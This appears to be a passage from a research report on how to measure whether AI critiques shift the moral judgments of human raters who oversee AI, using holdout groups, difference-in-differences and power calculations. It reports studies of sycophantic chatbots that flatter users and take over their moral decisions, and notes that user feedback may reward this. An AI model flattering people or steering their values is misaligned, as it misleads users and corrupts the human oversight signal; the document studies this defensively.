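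Even an effect of two points could matter if it built up. If someone had twelve conversations with an AI about the same issue, and each added a permanent shift of 1.9 points, the total would be almost 23 points. If the later conversations only repeated the first one's effect, the total would stay near 2. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. This may be the most important unknown for a rater who reads AI arguments every day.

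The researchers attribute the AI's success to the number of factual claims it made, about 37 checkable ones in an average conversation. When they made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A long AI critique could give a rater just as many claims, and she would seldom have time to check them all.

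### Influence without an attempt to persuade

In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, participants saw a biased neural network's answers without any arguments for them. Participants changed their answer about a third of the time when it differed from the network's. In a separate test where people saw nobody else's answer, they changed only about 4% of their responses.

The bias in participants' own first answers was barely visible in the first block of trials with the network and grew with repetition. They had shown a slight bias when they began the task alone, but it disappeared with practice before the trials with the network began. Telling participants that the network was another person weakened the effect but did not remove it, so trust in AI seems to explain part of the influence. Steady exposure to a consistent signal may explain much of the rest. Moral opinions may be harder to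 shift in this way.

Chatbots can also influence moral judgments by agreeing with users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. These chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the chatbot. Someone who asks for help after an argument with her sister could leave more convinced that she was right, even though nobody designed the chatbot to have that effect.

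Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in real use. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.) One category covered conversations in which users left moral judgments to the chatbot. In severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the chatbot called their partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the users to leave them. Users in these conversations nearly always asked for the chatbot's judgment and rarely argued with it.

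Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An overseer who checks code may therefore face less of this influence at work than one who rates personal advice.

These figures describe the potential for harm, not measured changes in anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found users who regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, but no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. They warn against treating this as evidence that there were none. Their method could find a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and a person who has adopted a chatbot's view of her marriage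 may not see a problem.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If developers train on that feedback, they may reward the chatbot for making moral decisions for people. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more worrying ones.

### From short experiments to overseers

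None of these studies followed people who judge AI systems for a living, and none of the experiments exposed people to AI daily for months. Teng and colleagues call for research over months or years, and Rahman and colleagues want to know whether temporary shifts accumulate or weaken as people get used to the technology.

Overseers could be harder to influence than the participants in these experiments, because their employers pay them to find faults and many work from written guidelines. But they also see far more AI output than a participant in a single session, and much of it may come from one model and express consistent opinions. The short experiments give no reliable way to weigh these differences.

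The direction of the changes affects what a comparison can find. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used made strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter. If AI critiques did the same to a company's raters, the average rating might hardly move even if many of them changed their minds. All three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people towards personal priorities, and a change like that would show up in the average.

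Temporary changes matter for overseers too. If a critique makes the dementia rater more accepting of a comforting lie for ten minutes, and she rates the answer in that time, her changed judgment is used to train the next model even if she returns to her old opinion later that day. The change is too brief to count as value drift, but it would still make her ratings a worse guide to what she normally thinks.

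An overseer's employer could try to distinguish temporary influence from value drift by testing her at the end of a working day and again after a two-week holiday, and testing the holdout judges on the same dates. A difference between her judgments and theirs that appeared only on the working day would suggest temporary influence, while one that persisted after the holiday would be better evidence of drift. The test would work only if she avoided AI during the holiday, which her employer would find hard to check.

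## Long-term holdout groups at technology platforms

Technology companies have long had to distinguish people's first reaction to a change from a lasting change in the people themselves, and long-term holdout groups help them do so. A person may click on a new button only out of curiosity, or ignore a useful advertisement because hundreds of bad ones have taught them to ignore all advertisements. A company could use much of the same method to set up a holdout group of AI overseers, but it would have far fewer people and much less control over what they see.

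### How a platform runs a holdout

Technology companies usually try out a change with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to group A, which keeps the existing product, or group B, which gets the change, and compare what the two groups do. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, these tests typically last only days or weeks. If the change does well, the company gives it to everyone, including group A, so there is no longer a group without the change to compare against.

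A holdout group is a set of users who don't receive new features even after the tests of those features end. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* explains the procedure. The company sets aside a share of its users, typically 1% to 5%, and keeps them on the old version of some part of the product while its teams release new features to everyone else. At regular intervals it compares the two groups. If ten features came out in six months, the comparison measures their combined effect. Eventually the old version differs so much from the current one that the comparison is of little use, so the company gives the holdout users the current version and starts again with a new group.

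People have to stay in the same group throughout a long-term holdout experiment. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company withheld news from 1% of its users in eight EU countries for two and a half months. Google kept the groups fixed to see what people learned from prolonged exposure. If it had reshuffled them every day, most people would have seen the change too rarely to learn from it.

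The equivalent for overseers would be a group of raters who work without AI critiques while their colleagues use critiques from a series of new models. Comparing the two groups would measure the models' combined effect, but the company could not determine from it which model was responsible.

### What short tests miss

A company could instead add up the results of its A/B tests. Martini (2023), in *Holdouts*, an article for the experimentation software company Eppo, says this total is usually too high and that one of the strongest reasons is the "winner's curse". Suppose a company tests 100 changes that have no effect. A few will look successful by luck, the company will launch those, and their measured effects will add up to a gain that doesn't exist. A holdout avoids this because it measures the launched changes again, with new data. Martini says a company should celebrate if the holdout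 confirms 80% of the total.

Spotify puts more weight on conflicts between changes. It reports that some features that had each tested well made the product worse when combined, though it gives no figures. Martini thinks such conflicts rarely explain a large gap, and cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected ones are rare and tiny. His explanation probably covers more cases, because luck inflates any set of results that a company has picked for being good.

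Short tests can also miss changes that take time, which matters most for value drift. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced the Outlook.com button with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, which looked like a success. But the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day, and the researchers believe people had been clicking out of confusion. Microsoft stopped the test early.

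Effects can grow over time as well as shrink. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month experiment on the audio service Pandora, in which people who heard more advertisements listened for fewer hours. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Similarly, a rater whose judgments shift in her first week with AI critiques might drift much further over two years or return to where she started. Her employer could not tell which from the first week.

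### Nine years without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users almost free of advertisements. It assigns people to the group when they open an account and does not tell them. In 2022 the group made up 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or roughly 14.5 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, most of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta at the time, used the group to test whether advertisements make Facebook less valuable to the people who see them.

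The researchers surveyed 39,717 ordinary users and 13,449 holdout users in 13 countries, and offered each a random sum between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They carried out a small share of the choices, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median price for giving up Facebook was $31.04 among people who saw advertisements and $31.95 among those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −$3.06 to $1.25, so there was no clear sign that advertisements had lowered the value people placed on Facebook. The survey would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more, about a tenth of the price. A later version of the study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025, has a slightly smaller sample and reaches the same conclusion.

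Facebook users with and without advertisements differed more in how they used the site than in how much they valued it. In the week before the survey, users with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on the site than users without them. A company that looked only at time might have concluded that advertisements had put people off. Overseers could show the same pattern. For example, after a year with AI they might approve answers faster even though their standards hadn't changed. An employer would therefore need to measure the judgments themselves.

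The experiment had run for nine years, but many participants had joined much later, so the researchers split the sample by how long people had been on Facebook. Even among the third who had been members longest, the median prices were close, at $46.29 with advertisements and $44.65 without, according to slides by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An employer could split its raters by time in the study. If AI were slowly changing their values, the difference between exposed and unexposed raters should usually be larger among those in the study longest.

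### Twitter's chronological feed

Twitter began a holdout in June 2016 to study its recommendation algorithm, which chooses and orders the posts people see. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) reports that the company randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group, which kept a chronological feed, and 4% to a treatment group, which got the algorithm. Each account stayed in its group for as long as it existed.

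People in the treatment group could temporarily switch the algorithm off, but Huszár and colleagues still counted them as treated. This dilutes the measured effect slightly. Removing them would have distorted the result more, because people who dislike recommendations probably differ from those who accept them, and the two groups would no longer have been comparable. Similarly, an exposed judge who gives up AI halfway through a study should still count as exposed, because otherwise only judges who liked AI would remain in the exposed group.

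*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) reports that Huszár and colleagues found the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. This result is about which posts reached people and does not show whether anyone's political views changed.

The groups were also in contact with each other. Suppose a woman in the control group follows her brother, who is not in it. The algorithm shows him a politician's post that he would otherwise have missed, and he shares it. The post then appears in her chronological feed, so the algorithm has influenced what she sees. People may also learn what kind of post the algorithm spreads and write more of it, and the control group reads those posts too.

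*A Biased Review of Biases in Twitter Studies on Political Collective Action* (2016) states that researchers who experiment with public posts have no effective way to separate the people they treat from the people they don't, because everyone on the network is connected. The review praises one team that sent private messages to selected users instead. These messages stay out of other people's feeds at first, but the recipients can still talk about what they read.

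Nearly everyone a control user followed was outside the control group. The experiment could therefore measure what happens when one person's feed changes on a Twitter that the algorithm has already shaped, but not what Twitter would be like without the algorithm. Spillover puts a holdout judge in much the same position as a control user.

### Google's post-period method

Google wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements, which its researchers call ads blindness. A long A/B test cannot easily measure this. If group B sees more advertisements than group A, its clicks will differ partly because there is more to click on and partly because its members have changed. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect is often much larger than the change in people,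 and that it varies with the seasons and with system updates, so even a small variation can hide the change in people. They tried to correct for this variation with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

They changed the experiment instead, dividing it into three periods:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see the same version, which lets the researchers check that the groups behave alike at the start.
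2. In the treatment period, which usually lasts about three months, group A stays on the old version and group B gets the new one. Nobody changes groups.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the same version again.

During the post-period, the groups see the same advertisements. If people in group B now click less often, the cause must be what they saw over the previous three months. Google normally compares identically treated groups to catch faults in its experiments, but here the difference between them is the effect being measured.

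This method gives no results until the treatment period ends, so Google added a second comparison that runs during it. Each day, Google picks a new random set of users from a very large pool that otherwise sees the old version, and gives them the new version for that day only. It compares them with group B, whose members have had the new version all along. Both groups see the new version that day, but only group B has had time to learn from it.

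Sadeghi and colleagues use a simple model that shows why this works. In a given week, the average behaviour of people who have just met the new version, and of people who have had it for months, is

Newcomers = α + β + τ

Long-time users = α + β + τ + δ

Here α is the starting level, β is whatever affects everyone that week (such as a holiday), τ is the immediate effect of the new version, and δ is the effect of what people have learned. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves only δ.

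Sadeghi and colleagues also propose a method that needs no extra groups. It subtracts the difference between groups A and B early in the test, τ, from the difference later on, τ + δ. They acknowledge that this can give the wrong answer if the immediate effect changes over time. With AI overseers, that effect would change whenever the company updated its model, so an employer could easily mistake a more persuasive model for a change in its raters.

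Using its own experimental designs, Google found that people's willingness to click changed and moved towards a new stable level. The conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that the change depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. On smartphones the effect was strong enough that Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues thought a fault in user tracking was unlikely to explain the differences, because the effects of such a fault would not be expected to vary with ad quality.

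### The same task without AI

Hohnhold and colleagues say that much of their method would work outside advertising. Nobody seems to have tried it on AI overseers, but it would need little change to study AI critiques instead of advertisements. Judges who see AI critiques and judges who don't would rate the same answers without AI help, before the exposure begins and again after it has gone on for some time.

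Take the company with the dementia assistant, and suppose it randomly gives half of its raters AI critiques from January to September and keeps the other half without them. The raters score how acceptable it is to tell a widow that her husband is at the shops, from 1 to 10. The averages below are invented:

| When | Exposed raters | Unexposed raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, nobody has critiques | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
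| September, exposed raters have critiques | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| October, nobody has critiques | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

If the company looked only at the September results, it would think its raters had drifted by 1.7 points. The October test suggests that 0.8 points of this came from a change in the raters themselves, and that the other 0.9 came mostly from having a critique on the screen. Both parts affect the training data, but removing the critiques would eliminate only the second.

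The 0.8-point difference may not all reflect a change in values. Raters who have relied on AI for nine months may be out of practice and read less carefully without it. The company could check for this by mixing in answers that contain plain factual mistakes. If exposed raters missed more of these mistakes than unexposed raters, some of the difference in their moral ratings could come from lost skill. A second test after a break would help rule out temporary influence.

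Google waited until its post-period for results, but the company could get them sooner by holding an AI-free session for everyone once a month, which would interrupt the exposure for only an hour or two. Google's daily comparison would be a poor choice here because it requires giving the new version to people who have not had it. If a different ten of the 200 unexposed raters tried the critiques each day, the whole group would have used AI within 20 working days. Google had so many people to draw on that few were selected often.

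An AI-free test also can't show whether exposed raters have learned to trust the critiques and stop arguing with them. The company could check by giving everyone critiques on the last day of the study, when exposing the holdout no longer matters. If the long-exposed raters followed the critiques much more closely than the newcomers did, that would suggest they had learned to defer, although some might follow them because they had come to share the values the critiques reflect.

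### How holdouts go wrong

A long-term holdout requires the company to maintain the old version of its product. Martini lists old code that engineers would rather delete, separate documentation, and support staff who need training on a product that few people still use. He also warns against freezing the holdout users' recommendation model while the company keeps updating everyone else's with recent data. The frozen model gets worse with age, which makes the new one look better than it is. Human raters' knowledge can become outdated in a similar way. If only the exposed raters hear about new research on dementia, the groups may differ because one of them is better informed. The company would have to give both groups the same news and guidelines, without using AI to write them.

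Holdout users rarely keep a completely unchanged version of the product. Spotify notes that most organisations still give them some updates, such as bug fixes and changes required by law. Facebook's holdout users may still see a few advertisements, for example in videos.

People also disappear from holdouts. A website often recognises visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, and loses track of them when they delete it or buy a new phone. In its news experiment, Google treated a person who logged out or reset her cookie as someone new. To check whether this distorted the results, it repeated the analysis using only cookies and accounts older than the experiment. An employer knows who its raters are, but raters can resign. If the ones who most enjoy working with AI quit the unexposed team, those who remain will no longer match the exposed team. Collis and colleagues checked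 for a similar problem at Facebook by confirming that both groups had been on the site for about equally long. If the raters had taken the January test, the company could run a better check by comparing the January ratings of those who left with the ratings of those who stayed.

Companies face constant pressure to end holdouts. Long experiments tie up users whom other teams want for their own tests, and they can delay new products, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out. The paper offers a way to stop sooner by predicting long-term effects from early changes in other measures, such as how often people log in. This method did considerably better than simple extrapolation in two experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, each with more than a million users. But it assumes that the early measures capture everything that past exposure will do to later behaviour, and nobody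 has found such measures for moral judgment. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on political opinions had faded months later, so a company that stopped early could be badly wrong about the final size of the change.

A team of unexposed raters would probably face even more pressure. They may work more slowly than their colleagues, and if the critiques catch dangerous mistakes, a manager will struggle to justify withholding them from anyone.

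### Few judges and little control

Platforms can hold out a tiny share of their users because they have so many. In Spotify's example, a 2% holdout from ten million monthly users is 200,000 people, which is still too few to detect small effects. Martini advises companies without Facebook's scale to skip holdouts if they can spare only 1% of their users. For a company with 500 raters, 1% is five people. It would have to keep a large share of its raters, perhaps half, away from AI, which would burden it much more than a holdout burdens Facebook.

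Clicks are also easy to collect, because a platform records them automatically every day and the recording doesn't change how people behave. Values are harder to measure because someone has to ask about them, and a rater who sees the same questions every month may remember her answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Facebook's survey shows that platforms can also ask people what they think, but each person answered only one question about what Facebook was worth to them.

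Google also had the advantage that its users learned in a regular way. Hohnhold and colleagues found that an exponential curve described this learning fairly well, and that the same learning rate fitted ten different changes to the system. On such a curve, if half of the learning happens in the first 30 days, three-quarters will have happened after 60 and seven-eighths after 90, so three months of data are enough to estimate the eventual total. There is no known curve for moral judgments, and a single striking argument might change them more than months of routine exposure.

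The biggest difference is that Facebook controls whether a person sees an advertisement on Facebook, while an employer can remove AI only from the screens its raters use at work. Unexposed judges, unlike Facebook's holdout users, also have to know that they belong to a special group, because someone must ask them to avoid chatbots at home. A judge who knows this might come to see herself as a defender of human judgment and mark down comforting lies more harshly as a result. The gap between her ratings and her colleagues' would then look like an effect of AI on her colleagues.

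Facebook can also assign people to a holdout group before they have seen any advertisements on the site. Most raters who join a company today have already read text written by AI, and many use AI every day. Random assignment would make the two groups alike in their past exposure, but the study could measure only the effect of further exposure. The unexposed group would also be difficult to replace. When Spotify releases its holdout users, it can choose new ones from millions of others and withhold the next set of features from them. An employer that released its unexposed judges would have to recruit the next group from people who had lived with AI for several years longer.

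## What a gap between exposed and unexposed judges measures

By October, the company with the dementia assistant will have four averages, one for each of its two groups of raters at the start of its study and one for each at the end. It can then measure AI's influence by subtracting one group's change from the other's. Ruling out other causes of the result is harder, and so is recruiting enough raters to tell it from chance.

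### Four averages and one gap

Suppose the company again gives AI critiques to a random half of its raters, and tests everyone without AI in January and October. Everyone scores the same set of answers both times, including the comforting lie, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable). The average scores below are invented:

| Judges | January | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
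| Exposed | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Unexposed | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The gap is the change in the exposed judges minus the change in the unexposed judges:

Gap = (58 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 5 points

Economists call this calculation difference in differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The change in insurance coverage in other states stands in for how much coverage would have changed in the expanding states without the expansion. Here, the unexposed judges' 3-point change stands in for how much the exposed judges would have changed without the critiques. That would have put them at 53, so the critiques account for the other 5 points.

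Changes in opposite directions, like those that Teng and colleagues found, would cancel out in these averages. The company can check for them by applying the same subtraction to the distance each judge moved, regardless of direction. Ordinary inconsistency would make both groups appear to move by about the same distance, so a clear difference between them would still suggest that AI had an effect.

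### What the subtraction assumes

The unexposed judges can serve as a baseline for the exposed ones only if both groups would have changed equally without the critiques. Economists call this condition parallel trends. The groups can start at different levels, because subtracting the January scores removes any constant difference between them, but it doesn't remove a difference that would have grown or shrunk during the year anyway. Random assignment makes parallel trends likely in large groups.

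Without random assignment, the measured gap can depend on the scale. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that parallel trends in wages do not imply parallel trends in the logarithm of wages, where changes are roughly percentages. Suppose a group of unexposed volunteers goes from 20 to 30, and the exposed raters start at 40. Without AI, the exposed raters might have risen by the same 10 points, to 50, or by the same 50%, to 60. Each assumption gives a different gap, and we can't tell from these scores which is right. If both groups started at the same score, the two assumptions would predict the same result.

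The January test also has to come before AI has any effect. If the company announces in December that half the raters will soon receive critiques, some may start practising with a chatbot over the holidays, and their January scores will already reflect some of its influence. Roth and colleagues call this anticipation. They also assume no spillover. The two groups have to lose judges at similar rates, too.

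The questions must also keep their meaning. Researchers who ask patients about their quality of life worry about response shift, a change in how people understand a question or in the standard they apply to it. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the programme had changed what people counted as dogmatic.

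In the same way, a rater who has spent ten months reading terrible answers might score the comforting lie 58 instead of 50 merely because she has seen much worse. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* calls this recalibration and distinguishes it from reprioritization, in which some parts of a concept come to matter more. Recalibration would be an error in a study of value drift, but the company wants to detect reprioritization, such as the rater now giving comfort more weight than honesty.

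Howard and colleagues proposed asking people at the end to rate their earlier selves again by their present standards. This would work poorly for judges because it relies on memory, and many people in Hall and colleagues' park experiment defended the opposite of what they had said minutes before. The company could instead have raters choose between an honest answer and a comforting one. Their choices wouldn't depend on how they use a 100-point scale, but measuring how strongly a rater prefers one answer takes many more questions.

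### How many judges it takes

Even if AI had no effect, two groups of judges would rarely change by the same amount. How large a gap must be to stand out from chance differences depends on the number of judges and on how much their individual changes vary, as measured by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 15 points, about two-thirds of judges change by within 15 points of their group's average change.

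The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the usual formula for the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect:

Smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × 15 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of exposed and unexposed judges. The 2.8 comes from two common standards, both measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The first standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI has no effect, which requires a result about 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. The second is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which adds another 0.84.

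To detect the 5-point gap in the example, the company needs about 141 judges in each group. If it can keep only 40 raters unexposed to AI and tests them against 400 exposed ones, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points. If the true gap were 5, the company would get a statistically significant result only about half the time. Even an unlimited number of exposed judges would lower the smallest reliably detectable gap only to 6.6 points, whereas splitting the same 440 people equally would lower it to 4. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that an equal split usually gives a study the most power.

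A standard deviation of 15 may be optimistic, because people's moral ratings vary from week to week. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated the questions about a week later. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by an average of 1.93 points on a seven-point scale. On a 100-point scale, that is a standard deviation of about 27 for a single question, and the company would need more than 450 judges per group. To reduce the standard deviation to 15, it would have to average each judge's answers to several questions, so that some of the random changes cancel out.

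The company can also make better use of its January scores. Simply subtracting them from the October scores treats regression to the mean as a change in the judge. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, the economist David McKenzie instead recommends using the first score to help predict the second, then comparing the groups. This method, called ANCOVA, helps most when people's answers are inconsistent. If the January and October scores had a correlation of 0.66, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the company would need about 117 judges per group instead of 141. McKenzie also recommends several rounds of follow-up for such answers, although each extra test gives judges another chance to remember their earlier answers.

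Other practical problems raise the smallest detectable effect again. If a fifth of the unexposed judges secretly used AI as much as the exposed ones, a study that could have detected an effect of 5 points would detect only effects above about 6. The company might assign whole teams to each group so that exposed judges don't discuss the critiques with unexposed colleagues, but teammates tend to answer alike and so provide less independent information. In the World Bank's example, even a weak resemblance within clusters of ten people raises the smallest detectable effect by 40%, which would turn 5 points into 7.

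### Volunteers who already dislike AI

The cheapest way to find unexposed judges is to advertise for people who don't use AI, but many applicants will strongly object to it. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who opposed it said they would still do so even if it proved beneficial.

Opponents of AI could match the company's raters exactly in January and still react differently to later events. Suppose newspapers report that a chatbot has been deceiving hospital patients. People who distrust AI might become 4 points stricter about comforting lies than ordinary raters would. The unexposed group would then finish at 49 instead of 53, and the measured gap would be 9 points even though the critiques had an effect of 5.

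The company could test both groups several times before the critiques arrive, to see whether their scores were already moving apart. But Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have little statistical power. With 141 judges in each group and the same standard deviation, the company could reliably detect only an earlier divergence of at least 5 points, which is as large as the gap it wants to explain.

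A better remedy is to recruit people who agree to join either group, and then assign them at random. But many people who like AI will not agree to give it up. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. It paid 57 developers $50 an hour to work on their own tasks, and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

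METR thinks it lost the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, so its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. A study of overseers might lose the raters who rely most on AI, who may also be the ones whose values have changed most. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. The company could also pay more, but it couldn't shorten the study because it is looking for slow changes. The company could give the January test to raters who refuse to join, to see how they differ from those who accept. Even a well-run study would describe only people who are willing to work without AI.

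### Judges who leave

Suppose the company starts with 200 judges in each group. All the exposed judges stay, but 40 of the unexposed ones leave because they are tired of working without AI. The remaining 160 may be more patient than average, or more suspicious of machines. About 40 of the exposed judges would presumably also have quit in the unexposed group, but nobody can identify them.

The economist David Lee proposed a way to calculate how much this could distort the gap. The company would remove the 40 exposed judges whose scores rose most and recalculate the gap, then put them back and remove the 40 whose scores rose least. If individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the 5-point gap could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. That range includes zero, so the company could no longer be sure that the critiques had made anyone more accepting of the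 lie. If only 10 judges had left, the range would be about 3.4 to 6.6, which is still useful.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, shows how wide these ranges can become. For one task, the analysis had to remove 29% of the control group, and an estimated effect of +0.77 became a range from −1.58 to +1.90. Lee's method also assumes that being assigned to one group rather than the other can only make people more likely to leave. That would be wrong if, because of their assignment, enthusiasts left the AI-free group and people who hate chatbots left the AI group.

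Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used a different correction in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They asked a chatbot to argue against people's conspiracy theories about attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk, and it reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. Some participants did not return for a second survey one to two months later, so in one analysis the researchers gave extra weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. This can correct for measured differences, such as earlier beliefs, but not for unmeasured ones, such as patience.

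It would be better to lose fewer people. The company could keep paying judges to take the October test even after they resign, and count them in their original group whatever they have done since. But paying people does not bring all of them back. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid participants a dollar for each session, and 356 of their original 461 returned after a week. To get nearly everyone back after ten months, the company would have to pay much more, and some of that money would go to people who no longer rate anything for it.

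### Judges who know their role

An unexposed judge knows which group she is in and may be unhappy about it. *In randomization we trust?* describes two reactions among people disappointed with their group, using terms from the methodologists Cook and Campbell. Some give up trying ("resentful demoralization"), and others look elsewhere for the help the trial denied them ("compensatory rivalry"). A disappointed judge might rush through the October test or start using a chatbot at home.

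Random assignment does not spread this disappointment evenly. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* gives the example of a trial in which 80 of 100 patients would prefer a drug and 20 would prefer therapy. Random assignment puts about 40 of the patients who want the drug in each group, so about 80% of the drug group are pleased with their treatment, compared with about 20% of the therapy group. Similarly, if most raters liked working with AI, most of the unexposed group could be disappointed.

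Judges may also try to give the results they think the researchers want. Some evidence suggests this matters less than one might expect. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson found in 2019, in a test with more than 12,000 participants, that telling people a study's hypothesis did not change the effects it measured. But a judge who has come to see herself as a defender of human judgment may have a stronger motive to give the expected results than those participants had.

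The company can't hide who is in which group, but it can avoid telling judges what it hopes to learn. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* suggests doing this in trials where patients know their treatment. The company might truthfully describe its study as research on how working conditions affect ratings, mix the questions about comforting lies with many others, and ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. The main drawback is that judges would know less about the study when they agreed to join it.

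The company could also ask people beforehand which group they prefer and randomize only those who don't mind. That leaves fewer judges, and they may be less affected by AI than enthusiasts. Another way to make the two jobs more alike is to give the unexposed judges critiques written by people, much as Costello and colleagues gave their control group an unrelated conversation. But the company would have to pay the writers, and the gap would then measure the effect of AI critiques relative to human ones, which could also change people's values.

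### Tests that change the answers

Taking the January test could affect how judges answer in October. Subtraction removes this effect if it is equal in both groups, but not if the test changes how judges respond to AI. A judge who scored the comforting lie in January may remember her answer and resist critiques that contradict it, or she may take more interest in critiques on the subject.

The psychologist Richard Solomon devised a design that can detect this. It randomly divides each group again, so that half its members take the first test and half do not, while everyone takes the last one. In the invented results below, the January test has made exposed judges less open to the critiques:

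| October score | Took the January test | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 58 | 61 |
| Unexposed | 53 | 53 |
| Difference | 5 | 8 |

In ordinary work, where nobody takes a January test, the critiques would move raters by 8 points instead of 5.

Real studies give little guidance on how often this happens. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) found only ten suitable studies with Solomon's design and concluded that the evidence was too weak to settle the matter. In one of them, from Norway, 70% of the young people who had answered a questionnaire before receiving sex education training reported using a condom six months later, against 51% of those who had only answered the questionnaire. Among those not given the questionnaire, the figures were 43% with training and 52% without. The training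 seemed to work only after the questionnaire, but one of the four groups had just 49 people, and the pattern was weaker after a year. In a study of cancer screening, health education seemed to have about twice as much effect on women who had not been interviewed first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Solomon's design also needs far more judges than the simple two-group study, which needs 282. To detect the 3-point difference between 5 and 8, the company would need about 784 judges in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, even if October scores varied no more than the changes do.

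An easier precaution is to make the first test harder to remember. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions. The company could go further and write two sets of questions. Half of each group would answer one set in January and the other in October, and the other half would answer them in the reverse order. McKenzie explains in another World Bank post that ANCOVA can handle different questions at the start and end of a randomized study, whereas subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both scores measure the same thing. Using different questions loses some precision, because answers to one set predict answers to another less well. If the company tests judges many times to follow their drift, it should also keep the later tests comparable with one another.

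### Why unexposed judges move too

The unexposed judges are still a useful baseline if their average goes from 50 to 53, because they are there to show how much judges change without exposure. McCambridge and colleagues list several influences that control groups help account for, including outside events, changes that come with time, and the effects of being tested. The judges may have read about the hospital scandal, gained experience with dementia cases, or grown used to the questions. Regression to the mean could also contribute if the company had chosen them for unusually strict answers in January.

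Without the unexposed judges, the company would blame its critiques for all 8 points and have no warning of changes that affect everyone. If both groups had reached 65, the gap would be zero, but the company would be training its next model on much more lenient ratings than before and would want to know why.

The 3 points may also include some influence from AI. Suppose 2 of them came from AI-written articles and conversations with people who use chatbots. Without AI, the judges would have reached only 51. The total effect of AI on the exposed judges, measured from 51, would be 7 points, but the gap would still be 5.

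## How AI reaches people who do not use it

The company can see that its unexposed judges finished at 53, but it can't see that they would have finished at 51 without AI. To interpret its 5-point gap, it has to work out how AI might have reached people who never received critiques, and how much it might have influenced them.

### Why untreated people change

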